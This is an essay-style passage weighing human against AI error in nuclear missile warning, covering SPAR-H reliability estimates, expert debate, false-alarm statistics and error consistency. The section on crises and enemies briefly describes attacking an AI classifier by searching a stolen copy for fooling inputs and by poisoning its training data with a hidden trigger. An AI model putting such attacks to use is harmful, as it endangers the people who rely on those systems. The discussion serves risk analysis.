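A highly complex problem has a multiplier of 5. Combined with extreme stress and short time, it raises M to 250 and the probability of error to about 72%. SPAR-H also lowers the estimate when operators have time to spare, but for a diagnosis it does so only if they have more than 30 minutes, which a crew facing a missile attack would never have.

The method also accounts for people who influence each other. If one operator has already made an error and a second is highly dependent on the first, the second's error probability rises from p to (1 + p) ÷ 2. An operator who would be wrong 1% of the time alone is then wrong 50.5% of the time. Reactor engineers thus already assume that a second person at the same screen may add little protection, as the flight-simulator experiments found.

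These figures are less precise than they look, because the multipliers are round numbers that rest partly on expert judgement, and different analysts can reach different results for the same task. SPAR-H has one factor for available time and another for stress, which includes the feeling of time pressure, so a careless analyst could count the same time shortage twice. IDHEAS-ECA, a newer NRC method, models how an operator's thinking can fail and includes the human error data behind its probabilities. Both methods are for reactor operators, who train on simulators for accidents that engineers understand fairly well. Applying their percentages to a missile-warning crew would be guesswork, though the adjustments would probably go in the same direction.

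Engineers also have no equally established table of multipliers for a machine-learning classifier or a language model. Stress and fatigue do not affect software, but unfamiliar data do, and nobody can say by what factor a given amount of unfamiliarity multiplies the error rate.

### The case that AI would reduce human error

The table helps explain why some people want AI in nuclear warning. Rautenbach (2022) argues in *On Integrating Artificial Intelligence With Nuclear Control* that machine learning could reduce human error and bias in nuclear decisions. It could assess far more intelligence data than an analyst can, and much faster, without anger or fear. On this view, AI would be most useful in a crisis, when human judgement is at its worst.

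Rautenbach's caveats weaken the claim that such a system would be unbiased. A model can learn the prejudices of the people who trained it, as Amazon's did when it favoured men in screening job applicants. A warning system trained by people who expect the worst of one country might give too much weight to that country's routine activity. Small changes to the input can also ruin performance. In one case he describes, adding one or two random pixels to the screen broke a system that had consistently won at Atari games. He concludes that governments should give leaders more time to examine the AI's output, for example by moving away from launch on warning.

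In CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* (2025), Sarah Mineiro, a former Pentagon official, favours AI tools in almost every part of nuclear command except the automated release of weapons. She argues that software can sort sensor data and work out flight paths faster, which leaves the president more of the 25 to 30 minutes before an intercontinental missile arrives. She doesn't claim that AI has a lower measured error rate than a warning officer. According to Breaking Defense's *ChatNC3*, Mineiro has also worked for Anduril, a defence-technology company.

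Her argument is consistent with human reliability analysis. In SPAR-H, giving people all the time they need for a diagnosis, rather than two-thirds of it, cuts the estimated probability of error from 10% to 1%, a larger reduction than removing extreme stress. But the people in charge must use the extra minutes for judgement. In the campaign against Iran, faster preparation of targets came with less checking. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, Mineiro's opponent in the debate, argued that if leaders don't know whether to trust the software, its early answer gives them one more uncertainty to resolve.

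The best support for Mineiro's side came from a human mistake that Scharre himself had brought up. In 2007 the US Air Force left six nuclear missiles unattended for 36 hours and flew them from North Dakota to Louisiana without anyone noticing. Chris Andrews of the National Defense University suggested that an automated alert might have helped, and Scharre agreed that such simple checks could be useful. Tracking weapons is a repetitive task with a known right answer, and boredom does not affect software. Scharre also accepted AI for recognising a mobile missile launcher in an image, but rejected it for predicting a surprise attack because there are no data to train it on.

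Lin tries to draw this line more systematically. He lists six conditions that make a use of AI in the nuclear field less risky:

- mistakes would do little harm
- companies already use something similar
- people have time to review the output
- someone can check the output against a known truth
- the rest of the system works without the AI
- another safeguard can limit the damage if the AI fails

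Predictive maintenance, in which software forecasts when a part will wear out, meets most of the six conditions. Judging whether an attack is under way clearly fails the first, third and fourth. Lin calls the conditions "incommensurate", meaning they have no common unit, and advises policymakers to consider how many are present. A count is a sensible first screen, but it treats every condition as equally important. A use that met five conditions and failed only the first could still be the most dangerous on the list.

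His main historical example is weaker. He writes that an AI combining all the early-warning data would almost certainly have taken the false alarm of November 1979 for a real attack, because a realistic test tape contains all the data a real attack would produce. That holds for an AI that received only the contaminated data. But the satellites and radars themselves showed no attack, which is partly how the crews recognised the alarm as false. An AI connected directly to those sensors would have had the same evidence.

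### Adding the machine changes the person

A human error rate measured without AI may not apply once people use AI. Stein (2026), in *AI-Assisted Safety Assessment*, makes this point about reactor regulators and supports it with medical experiments. In a large randomised study across 13 American states, an accurate AI model raised clinicians' diagnostic accuracy by 2.9 to 4.4 percentage points, while a systematically biased model lowered it by 11.3 points. When explanations accompanied the biased model's answers, accuracy was still 9.1 points below the starting level, and the improvement could have been due to chance.

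On those figures, a hospital that could not tell which kind of model it had bought would need at least a 72% to 80% chance of having the accurate one to break even on accuracy. A clinician therefore has at least three accuracy rates: one alone, one with good advice and one with bad advice. Warning officers probably do too, so a chart that compares the officer with the software leaves out the arrangement governments intend to use, in which the software advises the officer. In Stein's view, what matters is whether anyone will catch the AI's errors.

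### What twenty harmless alarms can prove

People who trust the present system often point out that no false alarm has led to a nuclear launch. Suppose there have been 20 serious false alarms. The true number is uncertain because governments keep such events secret and there is no agreed definition of "serious".

Let p be the chance that a serious false alarm leads to a launch. If the alarms are independent and equally dangerous, the chance that none of the 20 does so is (1 − p)²⁰. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

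(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.139, or 13.9%

A record of 20 alarms without a launch is compatible with a launch rate of about one in seven alarms, but also with a rate of one in a million. A state would need 299 alarms without a launch to bring the upper bound down to 1%, and 2,995 to bring it down to 0.1%.

Even a precise value of p would describe sensors, software, officers, procedures and leaders together, not the error rate of humans or machines alone. The alarms were also not equally dangerous, since one during the Cuban missile crisis was a very different test from one during a quiet week.

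There have been no real nuclear missile attacks to detect, so the historical record alone is consistent with any miss rate from 0% to 100%, for people or machines. If a crew detected all of 300 simulated attacks, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate would be about 1%, provided that a real attack came from the same mix of scenarios.

Scharre contrasts nuclear command with driving, where human and machine errors can be measured on one scale. Human drivers have a long and poor safety record, with about 30,000 deaths on American roads each year. Engineers can test self-driving cars on the same roads and compare deaths or injuries per mile. But self-driving cars also had accidents while engineers improved them, and Scharre doubts that learning from accidents would be acceptable in nuclear command.

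### Seeing only the histories without a nuclear war

The record may be even less reassuring, because a nuclear war could have killed the people who would have counted the alarms. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) describes this problem for disasters that kill their observers. If many copies of the world each had 20 serious false alarms, and any launch killed everyone, all the surviving historians would find 20 alarms and no launch, whether the risk per alarm was 1% or 50%.

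A nuclear war would probably leave survivors, so the effect would be partial. Suppose that, after a launch, only a fraction s as many people would be left to study the record, and let q = (1 − p)²⁰ be the chance of no launch. Among all the people who study such a record, the share who see no launch is:

q ÷ [q + s(1 − q)]

If s is 1, the share is q, and the upper bound on p stays at 13.9%. If s is 0.1, the share falls to 5% only when p reaches about 23.1%. If s is 0, the share is always 100%, so the record sets no upper bound on p.

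This reasoning is disputed. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a firing squad of 50 marksmen and finds himself alive. He could not have observed his own death, but he would still have good reason to suspect that they meant to miss. By the same logic, that anyone is here to count false alarms is evidence that the risk was not very high. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, argues that there is no such bias in the historical record. If that is right, the 13.9% figure stands, though it is still far too high to be reassuring.

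### Crises and enemies

The error rates for both the officer and the software come mostly from peacetime, and a crisis could change them in different ways. The officer may be frightened and short of sleep, while the software might receive data unlike anything in its training as an adversary disperses missiles, jams radars and fires conventional rockets. Scharre's statement in January 2025 that people can respond flexibly to new conditions and AI cannot is too absolute for the systems of late 2026, but wartime data are still lacking. The crew might also come to trust the software because it performs well in peacetime, and stop checking it just before it becomes less reliable.

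An enemy makes measured error rates even less useful, because he can choose the inputs. Suppose a classifier is wrong on one in 10,000 randomly chosen signals. An attacker with a stolen copy could try 100,000 variations in private and expect to find about ten that fool it. He would still need a way to get one of them to a real sensor. He could also poison the training data so that the system works normally until it receives a particular signal.

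*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang et al., 2023) showed how far average and worst-case performance can differ. Wang and colleagues trained programs to exploit weaknesses in KataGo, a system that plays the board game Go better than any human. The programs won more than 97% of their games against KataGo, although amateur players could beat the programs. KataGo's ordinary results would have placed it far above those amateurs without revealing the weakness.

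Enemies deceive people as well. Participants in the workshop that Pogrebna and Paul describe brought up *maskirovka*, the Russian military tradition of concealment and disinformation, before their simulated crisis began. Many assumed that any conciliatory signal would be a trick, which is also an error if the signal is sincere. An attacker cannot copy an officer and test 100,000 lies on him overnight, but a deception that fits what a whole government already believes can mislead many officers at once.

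### Whether people and machines fail on the same cases

Two judges with the same accuracy may be wrong about entirely different things. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, developed a measure of this called error consistency. It starts with the share of cases on which both judges are right or both are wrong, and subtracts the share that their accuracy alone would produce by chance:

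κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

Suppose an officer and a program each classify 900 of 1,000 tracks correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 810 tracks and both wrong on 10, so the expected agreement would be 82%.

| Both right | Only one right | Both wrong | Observed agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 200 | 0 | 80% | −0.11 |
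| 810 | 180 | 10 | 82% | 0 |
| 855 | 90 | 55 | 91% | 0.5 |
| 900 | 0 | 100 | 100% | 1 |

Both judges are 90% accurate in every row, but the number of tracks that both get wrong ranges from 0 to 100. When two judges are equally accurate, κ equals the correlation r in the earlier formula for team errors.

Geirhos and colleagues applied the measure to people and image-recognition networks. The networks tended to fail on the same images as one another, and so did the people, but consistency between the two groups was little above chance. A follow-up, *Partial Success in Closing the Gap Between Human and Machine Vision* (2021), used 85,120 judgements by 90 people and found that the best models had overtaken people on most sets of distorted images but still made different errors. Models trained on much more data often made more human-like errors. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein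 and colleagues, 2025) confirmed the general difference between people and machines but found that many reported differences between individual models could be due to chance.

Low consistency helps a team because each member can catch the other's errors, but it also makes a machine's errors harder for an officer to anticipate. If larger models come to fail on the same cases as people, officers may find the models' mistakes easier to understand but will catch fewer of them. All these studies used everyday images, so the consistency between a warning crew and its software is unknown.

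Schneier and Sanders (2025), in *AI Mistakes Are Very Different Than Human Mistakes*, make a similar argument about language models. People tend to err at the edge of their knowledge, or when they are tired or distracted, and they often know when they are unsure. Institutions have built safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate their dealers, for example, and surgeons mark the limb they will operate on. Language models, they argue, make mistakes that seem random, and can state an absurdity as confidently as a fact. If so, the conditions that methods like SPAR-H use to predict human error would predict little about a language model's errors.

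Machine errors are less random than they appear to users. Kim and colleagues found that different models often choose the same wrong answer, so their errors must follow some pattern. Schneier and Sanders also list weaknesses that models share with people, such as sensitivity to how a question is worded. Their contrast between human and machine errors is more useful as a warning against relying only on safeguards designed for human error than as a strict division.

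Human errors in a nuclear crisis may have patterns that reactor analysts do not count. The workshop participants identified seven biases:

- believing that one can control events
- assuming that the adversary acts in bad faith
- seeing one's own preparations as defensive and the enemy's as aggressive
- filling gaps in the evidence with prior beliefs
- deferring to the group or to senior people
- overconfidence
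- planning for the worst case

The workshop produced no error rates that could be compared with a machine's. Its participants played the same scenario three times in a fixed order, and the findings come mostly from what they said about it. They thought AI could strengthen or weaken these biases, and noticed that people trusted it when it confirmed their views and dismissed it when it did not. An officer who followed the software only when it agreed with him would be exactly as accurate as he was without it, but he would feel more certain.

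### Responsibility needs a separate test

An error rate describes a long series of decisions, while responsibility for a single decision depends on what a person knew, what they could have checked and what their job required. A program that errs half as often as an officer is not half as much to blame when it fails, because nobody can sensibly punish it. Its designers and the commanders who chose to use it may be to blame instead.

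Mineiro said in the debate that responsibility always returns to a person with authority. The moderator, Heather Williams, then asked whether one could always trace who was ultimately responsible if AI had contributed to the decision. "No. You would not," Mineiro replied. The president would be answerable for a launch order, but that would not identify who had labelled the training data, set the threshold for an alert or removed a warning from the display.

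The opposite danger is that the nearest person takes all the blame. Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. An officer who approves a wrong assessment after ten seconds, with no separate data, may have had little real control over the result. Human reliability analysis measures probability, not guilt, but it can help in judging such cases. If designers estimate in advance that half of trained officers would make the same mistake under those conditions, an inquiry has good reason to ask why the designers left the decision to one officer.
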